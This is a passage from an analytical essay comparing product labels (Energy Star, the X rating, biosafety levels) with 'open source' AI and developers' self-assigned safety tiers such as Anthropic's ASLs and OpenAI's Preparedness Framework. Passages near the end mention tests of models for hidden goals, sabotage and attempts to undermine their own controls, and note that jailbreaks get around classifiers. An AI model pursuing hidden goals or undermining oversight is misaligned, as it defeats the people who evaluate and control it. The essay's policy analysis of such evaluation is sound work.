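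Manufacturers had good reasons to stay in Energy Star when testing became more expensive, because federal purchasing rules and rebates made the label valuable and shoppers recognized it. A stricter privacy seal had no such support. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 privacy certificates and had a backlog of applicants. It then closed the program to new applicants, apparently because too few sites had joined. If TRUSTe had tightened its checks, many members could have moved to a laxer seal or done without one.

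Energy Star's critics also had power over its budget. Collins could propose legislation, and Congress was spending public money based on the label. TRUSTe, by contrast, could dismiss Edelman's study, and it did not settle with the FTC until eight years later.

The repair still depends on continued government funding. Marshall (2026) reported in *EPA hands Energy Star to DOE* that the Trump administration at one point considered eliminating the program. EPA began to reconsider after manufacturers, business groups and some Republicans objected, according to Energy Central's *E.P.A. Retreats From Plans to End the Energy Star Program*, which summarizes a New York Times report. Congress then directed at least $33,024,000 to the program for fiscal 2026, according to a coalition letter published by the engineering society ASHRAE (2026).

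EPA and DOE's *2026 Memorandum of Agreement on the ENERGY STAR Program* (2026) made DOE the program's lead agency for ten years, starting March 3, 2026, although either agency can withdraw with a year's notice. The trademarks and the manufacturers' partnership agreements will also move to DOE. According to EPA's *ENERGY STAR* page, the agencies released their transition plan on August 28, and the transfer will be complete by July 2027.

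DOE has relevant experience from writing the test procedures behind Energy Star's specifications, but its recent enforcement record is less reassuring. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond noted that DOE had shown little public sign of enforcing its mandatory efficiency standards for 14 months, until it sued a manufacturer on the day it signed the agreement with EPA. Contracting Business' *Department of Energy Takes Control of Energy Star Efficiency Program* (2026) reported that staff cuts had slowed the certification of new products. Such delays inconvenience manufacturers, but they damage the label less than hasty approvals like that of the monitor approved in 30 minutes.

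## "Open source" AI: a term nobody owns

Nobody owns the term "open source", so any developer can put it on a product and nobody can withdraw it. This makes it the closest thing AI has to the unregistered X rating. Energy Star and TRUSTe had owners who could refuse applicants, though they often did not.

Programmers use "open source" for software that anyone may use, study, change and pass on. AI companies have extended the term to models whose weights, the numbers a model learns during training, people can download. The term describes openness, not safety, but people attach hopes about safety to it. EU law spares some open-source models certain paperwork, partly because lawmakers expect openness to make the models transparent. *Açık Ağırlıklar* (Gözükeleş, 2026), a Turkish essay on AI openness, recounts that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued that July for spreading AI's power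 widely instead of centralizing it. Gözükeleş suspects some companies of talking about openness to improve their reputation or gain an advantage with regulators.

### How the trademark application lapsed

The term "open source" caught on in 1998, when some programmers wanted a name for "free software" that businesses would like better. Christine Peterson suggested it, although a friend in marketing had warned her that "open" was already vague and overused. This account comes from *"Open Source" Is Nobody's Property* (Mitchell, 2020). Kyle Mitchell is a software lawyer with a stake in the question, since people have attacked him for calling licenses open source without official approval.

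That approval comes from the Open Source Initiative (OSI), a nonprofit that promotes the term and inherited an application to register it. Bruce Perens had filed the application through Software in the Public Interest, the nonprofit behind the Debian operating system, and paid the fee himself. According to Tech Monitor's *Open Source Initiative gives up on trademark*, he then joined OSI and assigned the application to its co-founder Eric Raymond, while his old organization insisted that it still owned the application.

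The application to register "open source" as a trademark lapsed in June 1999. In a statement preserved on the Open Source Initiative's *Open Source Certification* (2007) page, Raymond wrote that there was "virtually" no chance of registration because the phrase was too descriptive, and that OSI was partly a victim of its own success in popularizing the idea. Mitchell explains that a made-up word such as KODAK is easy to protect, but competitors need descriptive words for their own products, so anyone who wants to own such words must show that buyers have come to connect them with a single source. Mitchell found "open source" on a Windows mailing list from 1993 and in a software company's marketing from 1996.

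Other insiders remembered it differently. Nelson (2000), in *Serious trademark trouble*, wrote for OSI that the trademark office had returned the application, nobody had acted on it, and OSI had decided it could not afford to defend the mark anyway. A board member told eWeek's *No More Mr. Open-Source Nice Guy* that the office had found the phrase too generic, which would have ruled out registration. Garrett (2007), in *For Approval*, understood from private mailing-list archives that Perens expected to lose and never sent the final paperwork.

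These accounts mostly fit together. The office objected and nobody answered, so it never issued a final refusal, though it probably would have. *Open source hardware trademark application rejected* recounts how a later applicant tried to register "open source hardware" for a web service, argued that the phrase was not merely descriptive, and lost. The MPA seems to have left X unregistered on purpose, whereas OSI wanted to register "open source" and probably could not have.

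### A mark for the license

In the same 1999 statement, Raymond announced a certification mark, "OSI Certified", for software whose license OSI had approved. Rosen (2000), OSI's lawyer, wrote in *Open Source Trademark Application* that OSI was already using the mark and had applied to register it. He was also preparing to challenge an outsider's new application for "Open Source", so the fear that someone else might claim the phrase had a real basis.

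Nelson reported no trouble defending the new mark, but it did not stop a vendor from writing "open source" on the box without it. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) lists its name, its logo and "OSI Approved Open Source License" among its marks, and its current trademark guidelines do not mention "OSI Certified". Mitchell points out that OSI's registrations disclaim the words "open source" by themselves, much as the MPA disclaims "rated".

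Raymond therefore told buyers to look for the mark or else read the license, and not to buy software falsely labeled open source. OSI would have to rely on "market pressure".

### Polite notices, then public ones

OSI publishes an Open Source Definition, adapted from Debian's guidelines, and a list of the licenses it has approved under that definition. A license may not, for example, discriminate against persons or groups (point 5) or against fields of endeavor (point 6). OSI has to judge each license only once, because developers then name the license they use and anyone can look it up on the list.

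For some years this was enough. Michael Tiemann, OSI's president, recalled in *Will The Real Open Source CRM Please Stand Up?* that every two or three months somebody would report a company misusing the term. OSI would write politely to the company, which would apologize and describe its software differently. Around 2006 vendors began to argue back. Some claimed as much right as OSI to define the term, and others insisted their licenses already met the definition.

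Tiemann named SugarCRM, a vendor of customer-management software, and asked vendors and reporters to reserve "open source" for software under an OSI-approved license. Many of these disputes concerned "badgeware", software whose license required users to display the vendor's logo. Socialtext, another vendor, spent months reworking its terms until OSI approved them. LWN's *Open-source badgeware* (2007) reported that many programmers still did not want such licenses to count as open source. SugarCRM had dropped its own attribution license by August. According to The Register (2007), it complained of hypocrisy because Socialtext's approved license went further than its own had.

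Public criticism did move vendors, then, although it also drew OSI into an argument over where the line should be.

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) later thought the courts supported it as well. Neo4j, a database company, had added a commercial restriction to a standard open-source license. Another company removed the restriction and advertised the result as "100% open source". A federal trial court found the advertising false, and the Ninth Circuit upheld that finding in 2022. In *Court affirms it's false advertising to claim software is Open Source*, OSI welcomed the ruling as confirmation of what the term means.

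The ruling was much narrower. Mitchell (2022) showed in *The Open Source Initiative Did Not Win Neo4j v. PureThink* that both sides had agreed to argue only about whether the defendants were entitled to remove the restriction. Neither court mentioned OSI, and the appeals court marked its decision as not precedential. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that defends free-software licenses, added that the appeal concerned only a preliminary injunction. By January 2025 the case was before the Ninth Circuit again. The case shows that a competitor can challenge a false "open source" claim without owning the term, but a court would still have to decide what the term means to buyers.

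### Llama

In July 2023 Meta released the language model Llama 2 and called it "the next generation of our open source LLM". The Register's *Meta's Llama 2 is not open source* (2023) rejected that description. The Open Source Initiative (OSI)'s *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source* said that the license restricted commercial use by some companies, which broke point 5 of the Open Source Definition, and that the use policy banned certain purposes, which broke point 6. OSI asked Meta to correct its wording. The Decoder's *Meta's LLaMa 2 is not open source, says open source watchdog* reported that EleutherAI, a research group that releases its own models, accused Meta of spreading misinformation.

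Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* requires a company to get separate permission if its products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out. This commercial limit applies to very few companies, but open-source licenses give the same rights to everyone, including Meta's largest rivals.

The use policy matters more for safety. It restricted work in areas such as controlled substances and critical infrastructure, and OSI objected that such work could benefit society. Under the definition, a developer that forbids dangerous uses in its license cannot call its system open source, so buyers cannot treat the term as a sign of safety.

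After October 2024, the Open Source Initiative's *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source* again criticized Meta, saying that it had kept the old restrictions, added new ones and continued to use the term "open source". It also said that the newer licenses excluded anyone in the European Union, which was an overstatement. The Llama 4 policy withholds rights only to multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, and only from people domiciled in the EU and companies based there. People in the EU may still use products built on the models. Meta blamed "regulatory uncertainties" for the restriction, according to The Decoder's *Meta releases first multimodal Llama 4 models*.

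Meta gave in to the MPA over "PG-13" within two months, but OSI, which had no trademark on "open source" to enforce, was still asking Meta to stop misusing the term more than a year after its first request. Trademark law does not explain the whole difference, because Meta could easily replace "PG-13" but had no equally attractive substitute for "open source".

### The Open Source AI Definition

OSI's original definition did not settle what a developer must release with a model, because a model has no source code in the ordinary sense. OSI consulted more than 100 people from 27 countries and published the Open Source AI Definition on October 28, 2024. According to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0* (2025), a developer must release the weights and the complete code used to train and run the system. The developer must also provide enough information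 about the training data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent system", but need not release the data itself.

That exception caused most of the trouble. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* defends it in two ways. The older definition requires source code in the form a programmer would prefer for making changes, and the volunteers who worked on the AI version concluded that training code mattered more than data for changing a model. Developers also often cannot legally share data. A hospital, for example, may be allowed to train on patient records but not to publish them. The AI definition therefore requires developers to share data they may legally pass on, say where to find data that others can inspect or buy, and describe unshareable data in detail.

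The legal argument is strong. The argument about modification is weaker, because the definition also promises the freedom to study a system, and OSI concedes that training data is important for doing so. FOSS Force's *Avoid OSAID* (2025) reported that critics also doubted whether "open source" could ever apply to AI and feared that stretching the term would make it useless. One of the two critics it featured was Perens, who had tried to register the phrase. The Software Freedom Conservancy thought OSI had acted too early, when there were so few systems to examine that it was bound to accept what the first companies had done.

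The New Stack's *The Case Against OSI's Open Source AI Definition* (2024) quoted a reply from OSI board member Carlo Piana, who said the definition could change as people learned more about modifying models. SiliconANGLE's *OSI clarifies what makes AI systems open-source* (2024) reported that Meta rejected the definition for its own reasons as soon as it appeared.

Volunteers tested existing models against the definition. OLMo, from the research institute AI2, and four others passed. Falcon and two others would probably have passed with different legal terms. Llama 2 failed, along with models from Microsoft, Mistral and Elon Musk's xAI. OSI said these results were "not certifications of any kind" and that it would continue to review only legal documents, not individual AI systems.

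That policy works for ordinary software because the license settles most of the question. For AI, it leaves out the hardest part, which is checking whether a description of the data is good enough. Someone would have to train a second model from the description and compare the two, which almost no critic could afford for a large model. No organization has taken on that job.

### When the law rewards the term

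The EU's AI Act gives developers a legal reason to care whether a model counts as open source. Article 53(2) exempts providers of some free and open-source models from keeping technical documentation for the authorities and from giving information to companies that build on them. The recital behind this exemption, which Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) quotes, refers to research, innovation and economic growth. These providers must still respect copyright and publish a summary of their training content.

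The Act has its own test, which differs from OSI's:

| | Open Source AI Definition | AI Act exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Public | Public |
| License | Freedom to use, study, modify and share | Access, use, modification and distribution |
| Training code | Complete | Not required |
| Training data | Shared where legal, otherwise described in detail | Public summary |
| Who judges a model | Nobody | The European Commission |

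According to BDO's *Navigating the AI Act*, a license fails the EU test if it bans commercial use or limits the number of users, and the developer may not charge for access. Llama's 700-million-user clause would therefore seem to disqualify it. Meta could still call Llama open source in its advertising, but it could not use the term to avoid the documentation.

Attaching a benefit to the term gives developers more reason to claim it, but it also gives a public authority the power and a reason to reject their claims. Rebates had the same two effects on Energy Star. inno3's *Open Source and AI* warns that the Act leaves room for false claims because it guarantees neither access to training data nor a practical way to reproduce a model. A developer could satisfy the Commission and still fall far short of OSI's definition.

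According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act's requirements for models with "systemic risk" apply whether or not the model is open. Providers of these models, which are the most powerful ones, must notify the Commission and take steps to keep them safe and secure.

### Has the term survived?

One can read this history as a success, in which a term without an owner kept a fairly stable meaning for decades because licenses are short public texts that programmers and company lawyers read. Vendors depended on those readers' goodwill, so a public correction hurt them. Mitchell doubts this account, arguing that the term never had one agreed meaning and that OSI has been reluctant to support independent surveys of what developers take it to mean. Without such surveys, the best evidence is the statement by OSI's own president that vendors who received OSI's early notices usually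 gave way.

Nobody can check a model's training data by reading a document, but that does not explain why this arrangement failed with Llama. Anyone could read Meta's license, and critics found the offending clauses within days. Public scrutiny exposed the false label but did not make Meta drop it. Meta had little to fear from annoyed programmers, many of whom wanted the model, whereas SugarCRM had needed programmers' approval to enter its market.

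Usage in 2026 gives each account some support. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* reports that half of the ten most-used open models have an OSI-approved license, though having such a license does not mean a model meets the AI definition. *Open Source AI Discovery*, a study of models that their makers present as open, found that more than half of its sample had no known license and that flagship models increasingly come with custom licenses that restrict use. Hugging Face (2026), the main site for sharing models, uses "open source" loosely for the whole field.

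OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026) concludes that the AI definition did not gain support and that people have moved to the phrase "open weight". OpenUK is not a neutral judge of OSI, because its head, Amanda Brock, was the other critic in the FOSS Force article, but the change in vocabulary is easy to see. OSI now explains the difference between the two terms to policymakers, and its *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) announced in November 2026 that OSI had held the first of several meetings on the definition's future. "Open weight" is a narrower claim than "open source", and anyone can check it by trying to download the model.

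### Claiming a better label, or a worse one

Pornographers used X to make their films look more explicit, and their claim was mostly true. An X officially meant only that a film was for adults, and theirs were, so a false-advertising suit would have failed. A developer that calls a restricted model open source wants to look more generous than it is. If a court accepted something like OSI's definition, the claim would be false and a competitor could sue over it, as Neo4j did. A developer that overstated its safeguards could face the same kind of suit.

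Misuse of "open source" also affects honest users differently than misuse of the X rating, which serious film-makers abandoned. The term distinguishes OLMo's developers less when Meta uses it too, but they have no reason to give it up and good reason to complain. "Open source" is therefore more likely to become vague than disreputable. In AI it now covers everything from OLMo, with its published training code, to a model that some companies may not use without Meta's permission.

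## AI Safety Levels and other tiers that developers assign to their own models

Unlike "open source", which nobody owns, every safety tier has a clear author. Anthropic coined "AI Safety Level", and OpenAI wrote its own definitions of "High" and "Critical" capability. Changes to what these names mean have come mostly from the companies themselves, which have revised them several times, usually with a stated reason.

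### What a developer claims with a tier

A developer that assigns a safety tier to its model makes claims about how dangerous the model could be and how well the company guards it. The developer sets a capability threshold in advance, such as the ability to significantly help someone with a basic scientific education make a biological weapon. It also sets the safeguards that a model at that threshold needs. Then it tests the model and decides for itself whether the model has reached the threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough.

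Anthropic published the first scheme of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. The policy's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely follow the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. In the first version, ASL-2 covered models with early signs of dangerous capabilities, and ASL-3 covered models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse. Anthropic left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined because it could not yet say what such models would need.

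The ASL-3 protections in the current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) include classifiers, which are separate AI programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. Anthropic also controls who can get exemptions from the classifiers, pays outsiders to find jailbreaks (prompts that get around the safeguards), and takes security measures. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. They then share that decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board.

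OpenAI's equivalent is the Preparedness Framework, which it rewrote in April 2025. A model has High capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability if it could open up new ones. OpenAI tracks capabilities in biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence, and OpenAI's leadership decides. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "Critical Capability Levels" in much the same way.

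Developers often cannot tell which side of a threshold a model is on. In announcing the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but more powerful models were available by the time such trials finished. Anthropic therefore activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule the danger out, although it had not established that the model needed ASL-3. OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology that July for the same reason.

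### How the meaning of ASL changed

Anthropic keeps a changelog at the end of the policy, so anyone can trace the redefinitions.

The first big change to the meaning of Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) came in October 2024. Until then, an ASL had described both models and the safeguards around them. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the ASL Standards are only "technical and operational measures". Anthropic wanted to match safeguards to particular capabilities instead of putting a whole model into a category, which makes sense because a model can be dangerous in biology and harmless in other fields. But someone who had learned in 2023 that an "ASL-3 model" was a dangerous one now had to read the phrase as a description of Anthropic's precautions.

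The same revision loosened the requirements of the levels. Anthropic replaced its list of ASL-3 safeguards with a more general description of what they should achieve. It also removed the ASL-2 security standard's commitment to protect against distillation, in which someone copies a model by training another on its answers. It reasoned that ASL-2 models were not yet dangerous enough to need that protection.

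In March 2025, Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level by the time it was developing models at the level below, saying that capabilities don't come in neat groups. It promised to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

The most disputed change took effect on May 14, 2025. The ASL-3 security standard had excluded from its scope only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working for a foreign government. The new wording excluded all sophisticated insiders, with or without government backing. Anthropic (2026), on its page of policy updates, calls this a minor revision to a footnote. The company activated ASL-3 eight days after the change.

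Anthropic argued in the changelog that the biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a widely shared jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft. It thought employees hardly affected the risk because few of them could steal a model. That is plausible if the thief keeps the model, but an employee who published the stolen weights would also give large numbers of people an unguarded model. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, objected that Anthropic had weakened the standard just before it had to meet it. Anthropic may well have been right about the risk, but outsiders cannot tell whether its security would have met the standard as it stood in early May.

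Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. According to an appendix to the current version, the company still uses ASLs for its current safeguards but no longer for those that future models will need, because it found fixed lists of future controls too rigid. At each threshold, it now recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that catastrophe has not become much more likely. The rewrite also removed the opening promise of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

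Anthropic gave two main reasons. If it stopped to build safeguards while less careful rivals continued, those rivals would set the pace, and some of the strongest protections were more than any single company could provide. The research organization RAND had judged that a company could not yet achieve the security needed to stop the most capable governments from stealing a model. Anthropic wrote that it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's spirit.

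That last argument has some merit. Anthropic dropped its higher levels before putting any model in them, when it could have kept the names and weakened the levels. The MPA dropped X only after the rating had become useless to serious film-makers. However, Anthropic's scale now stops at ASL-3. Anthropic has promised to keep protections at least that strong, but customers can no longer look up what ASL-4 would have required.

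Trademark law would have done little to prevent this. Even if a separate body had owned "ASL-3" as a certification mark, a broad certification statement would have let that body change the requirements, as the owner of SWISS MADE did. Anthropic's changelog includes reasons for the changes, and the company publishes marked-up copies showing most of them. This is more informative than anything the law would have required. *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also covered the thresholds Anthropic had revised since the previous report.

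In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review on his newsletter, Mowshowitz accepts that a company must sometimes loosen its rules, since otherwise it would never dare to write strict ones. But he thinks Anthropic and OpenAI do it too easily, especially when a release is pending. He would rather a company honor a threshold it has come to think is pointless than loosen it. The May 2025 footnote fits his complaint better than the 2026 rewrite, which Anthropic announced and defended at length.

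### OpenAI's missing levels

OpenAI has also redefined its tiers. Its first framework, from December 2023, had four levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical. OpenAI scored each model before and after applying safeguards and could release only those that scored Medium or lower afterward. The GPT-4o assessment it published in August 2024 rated the model Medium for persuasion and Low in the other categories.

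The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework removed the Low and Medium levels. OpenAI explained that these levels had played no part in carrying out its safety work. Removing them may not have affected its staff, but the public lost information, because a model that shows some worrying ability now looks the same as one that shows none, as long as both fall short of High.

The meaning of "High" also changed. Under its first framework, OpenAI could not sell a model that still scored High after safeguards. The label now refers to a model's capabilities before safeguards, and OpenAI sells High models once it considers their safeguards sufficient. Someone who remembered the old rule could easily misread the new label as an admission that OpenAI had broken that rule.

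OpenAI also added a clause that lets it relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It says that it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and determine that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The safeguards behind a High label still depend partly on what OpenAI's competitors do.

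Anthropic's earlier policies had a similar escape clause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund published by the research organization GovAI, says that the 2023 version applied only in an extreme emergency, while the 2024 version applied whenever a rival was about to reach one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

### Reasons not to declare a threshold crossed

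Williams and Freund disliked the 2026 rewrite at first, mainly because it dropped the commitment to pause. They became more positive as they studied it. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred honesty about constraints to promises the company would not keep. They also valued the new Risk Reports, which cover models that Anthropic uses internally. But they feared that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the reports. They also objected that Anthropic would still be "grading its own homework", since it sets its goals, judges its progress and chooses what to redact.

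Anthropic argued that its own old policy gave it a reason not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause. Film studios had a similar incentive when an X could halve a film's income, but they had to cut scenes to avoid the rating. A developer with ambiguous test results can sometimes avoid a tier by interpreting those results generously.

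Events in 2026 give the argument some support. On February 10, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to write a detailed case that it had dealt with the risks of a model pursuing its own goals. Two weeks later, the new policy replaced the threshold with a higher one, and the obligation disappeared. Anthropic still published a report on Opus 4.6's potential for sabotage.

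The new threshold, for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, has been hard to define, and Anthropic revised it in April and again in July 2026. It is now crossed if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress reaches double its normal pace largely because of automation and seems likely to accelerate further. Double the pace means as much progress in one year as Anthropic would otherwise expect in two, not twice as much output from its researchers.

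In August Anthropic reported that the acceleration was less than twofold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw the private version of the report and calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking the models had not. Honest experts could disagree about a gap this small, and Anthropic decided whether its own models had crossed the threshold.

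On November 10, in an amended prospectus for its stock-market listing, the company reported that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to have met the threshold. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

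Anthropic declared a major threshold crossed only after it had reduced what crossing it would require of the company. It recommends that at this threshold the whole industry have security that could withstand well-funded attackers, roughly what its old policy called ASL-4 security, but it does not commit to that level itself. It has committed to security research, to logging all critical AI development, and to testing its models for hidden goals. The timing does not prove that the lighter requirements led to the declaration, because the evidence of acceleration had also grown during the year.

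### Who would borrow an ASL?

Producers could put an X on a film for free, and the rating helped sell tickets. The AI equivalent would be a developer putting "ASL-3" on its own model without Anthropic's approval. No other developer seems to have done this, although Williams and Freund count 11 other companies with similar frameworks. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted their frameworks within months of Anthropic's and used their own terms.

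A developer that borrowed Anthropic's AI Safety Levels would have to name a competitor's standard and admit that its own model might be dangerous. It would also tie itself to a document that Anthropic can rewrite. A developer can avoid these problems by writing its own scale, which it can revise whenever it likes. Film ratings attracted outside use because theaters and the public recognized only one set of them. AI has no shared scale to borrow from, so a company that wants to look careful can invent a tier.

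This protects the name "ASL-3" better than a trademark would, but it makes models harder for customers to compare. A business comparing a model under ASL-3 safeguards with a High model from OpenAI has to read two long policies to find out whether the companies set their thresholds at the same level. Moviegoers would have had a similar problem if each studio had invented its own ratings.

A shared certification mark would solve this, but a company that sells models could not own the mark, so Anthropic would have to hand the levels to a separate body. That body would need a standard it could apply evenly. Since 2026, Anthropic has instead moved from lists of controls toward arguments that people have to judge case by case. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that one company's idea of a good argument may differ from another's. It thinks the best long-term answer is for third parties to decide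 which developers must make such arguments and which arguments are good enough.

Danger tiers do not seem to have stigmatized AI models so far. Anthropic sells models under ASL-3 safeguards and OpenAI sells models it rates High, and no group of customers seems to have refused them. X-rated films lost much of their audience to age limits and advertising bans, but a danger tier excludes almost no customers, and most businesses that buy a model want it to be powerful.

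### Danger as an advertisement

A model that could help make a biological weapon probably also knows enough biology to be useful to a drug company. A developer's warning about a model's danger can therefore also advertise its power, and customers may find the warning more convincing than a boast. In February 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted that the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex was the company's first to reach High for cybersecurity. To a programmer, that sounds much like a recommendation. But in the same post Altman announced a pilot scheme to vet people who wanted the model for security work, so he may simply have been explaining the restrictions.

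Anthropic's prospectus raises the same suspicion, because the company was telling investors that AI would soon make its research much faster, which they might well welcome. But the filing also warns that people may find the company's work difficult to understand and control, and a company selling shares has legal reasons to disclose such things. Zinner also found no separate announcement of the threshold in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, where a company that wanted to use it as advertising would probably have put one.

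The comparison with the X rating is weaker here because declaring a tier places a burden on the developer. A pornographer could print XXX on a poster and do nothing more, but a developer that declares ASL-3 has to run classifiers that block some requests and sometimes frustrate honest users. Developers also gain less from exaggerating a danger than pornographers did. Pornographers sold what the label advertised, while the ASL-3 safeguards exist to withhold from customers the ability that put the model in that tier.

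A safety tier can also advertise caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes that many people joined the company because of some responsible practice. He says that when these recruits, at his request, mention the practice to the companies they turned down, those companies become much more interested in it. He reports a similar effect with customers and the media. Amodei has an obvious interest in this account, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind did adopt frameworks soon after Anthropic published its own. A developer that profits from a reputation for caution has less reason to hide danger but more reason to overstate its safeguards.

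Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence of caution than labels. On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Williams and Freund had regretted the loss of the old pause commitment partly because a real pause would be a credible signal that the company took the risks seriously. Amodei's pause applies to releases, and he still thinks pausing AI development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable.

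### Why biosafety levels have kept their meaning

The biosafety levels (BSLs) that Anthropic imitated are a useful comparison because they have lasted four decades without a trademark. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health set them out in a handbook first published in 1984. At BSL-1, students can handle harmless bacteria on an open bench. BSL-3 laboratories, which work with germs such as the tuberculosis bacterium, have self-closing double doors and air that flows inward. At BSL-4, scientists studying Ebola wear sealed suits or work through sealed cabinets. The CDC does not license the term, and a laboratory can call itself BSL-3 without certification from a national body.

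The biosafety handbook describes doors, airflow, clothing and procedures, so an inspector can compare a laboratory with the text. Nobody can inspect the danger of an AI model in the same way. Biologists also classify hazards separately from precautions, sorting germs into four "risk groups" and using biosafety levels only for laboratories. Anthropic moved closer to the biosafety system in October 2024, when it limited its AI Safety Levels to safeguards.

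American law and federal funding conditions support biosafety levels. Institutions that take NIH money for research on recombinant DNA must follow NIH's containment rules and have a committee review the work. Laboratories that hold the most dangerous germs must register with the federal government and accept inspections. In 2019 the CDC ordered the Army's infectious-disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland, to stop work on such germs, partly because of problems with how it decontaminated wastewater. No outside body can order a developer to stop work for overstating an AI Safety Level, although some laws now require large developers to publish safety frameworks.

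Laboratory workers also have a personal reason to want the label to be accurate, since they may be the first to fall ill if it is false. A jailbroken model would put an AI company's staff at no more risk than anyone else.

The biosafety level system has some weaknesses. Many universities describe some laboratories as "BSL-2+", an unofficial level whose requirements vary between institutions, much as the meaning of XXX varied. GAO reported in 2009 that no federal agency knew how many BSL-3 laboratories the United States had. After the Covid-19 pandemic began, scientists argued over whether the Wuhan Institute of Virology should have worked with bat coronaviruses at BSL-2, but both sides agreed on what BSL-2 meant.

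In 2020 the World Health Organization dropped the numbered levels from its laboratory manual because it preferred that laboratories assess each risk and choose precautions to match. Anthropic had a similar reason for abandoning lists of future safeguards. American laboratories still use the numbers because their funding and inspections refer to them, whereas Anthropic's levels had no outside users who could hold the company to them.

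### Outside assessors in late 2026

Anthropic's policy has provided for some outside review since February 2026, but it requires a full review only when a Risk Report covers models past the automated-research threshold and its public version leaves out important information. When Williams and Freund called for more outside review, the company held that no established organizations did this kind of work.

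In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its models, and METR thought the sample and the wording of the questions made the results nearly useless as evidence about risk.

In October, METR reviewed another part of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any of it. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed only minor wording and some of their methods in response to its comments. But they worked only from Anthropic's internal report.

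Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. Evaluators should have no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially. Boero's French report on the plan, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), stressed that Anthropic could not veto the six evaluators' conclusions. Anthropic can still require narrow redactions, and its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

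METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the evaluators could freely share their broadest conclusions, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other companies speed up their AI development. METR could disclose the redactions and publish a table of the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic had found nothing to redact when METR had less access. Deeper access therefore gave the evaluators a better basis for their judgment, but readers had to take more of it on trust.

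That is still much better than self-declaration. METR said publicly that Anthropic might have missed its own threshold, which outsiders could not have learned from the public report. Five days later, the company declared that it had met the threshold. But Anthropic's November determination rests on forecasts, and METR lists forecasts for future models among the evidence it could not share.

OpenAI followed on November 16. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. They publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at the company, looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Apollo insisted on the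 right to explain publicly what limited its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own tests for deception and similar behavior.

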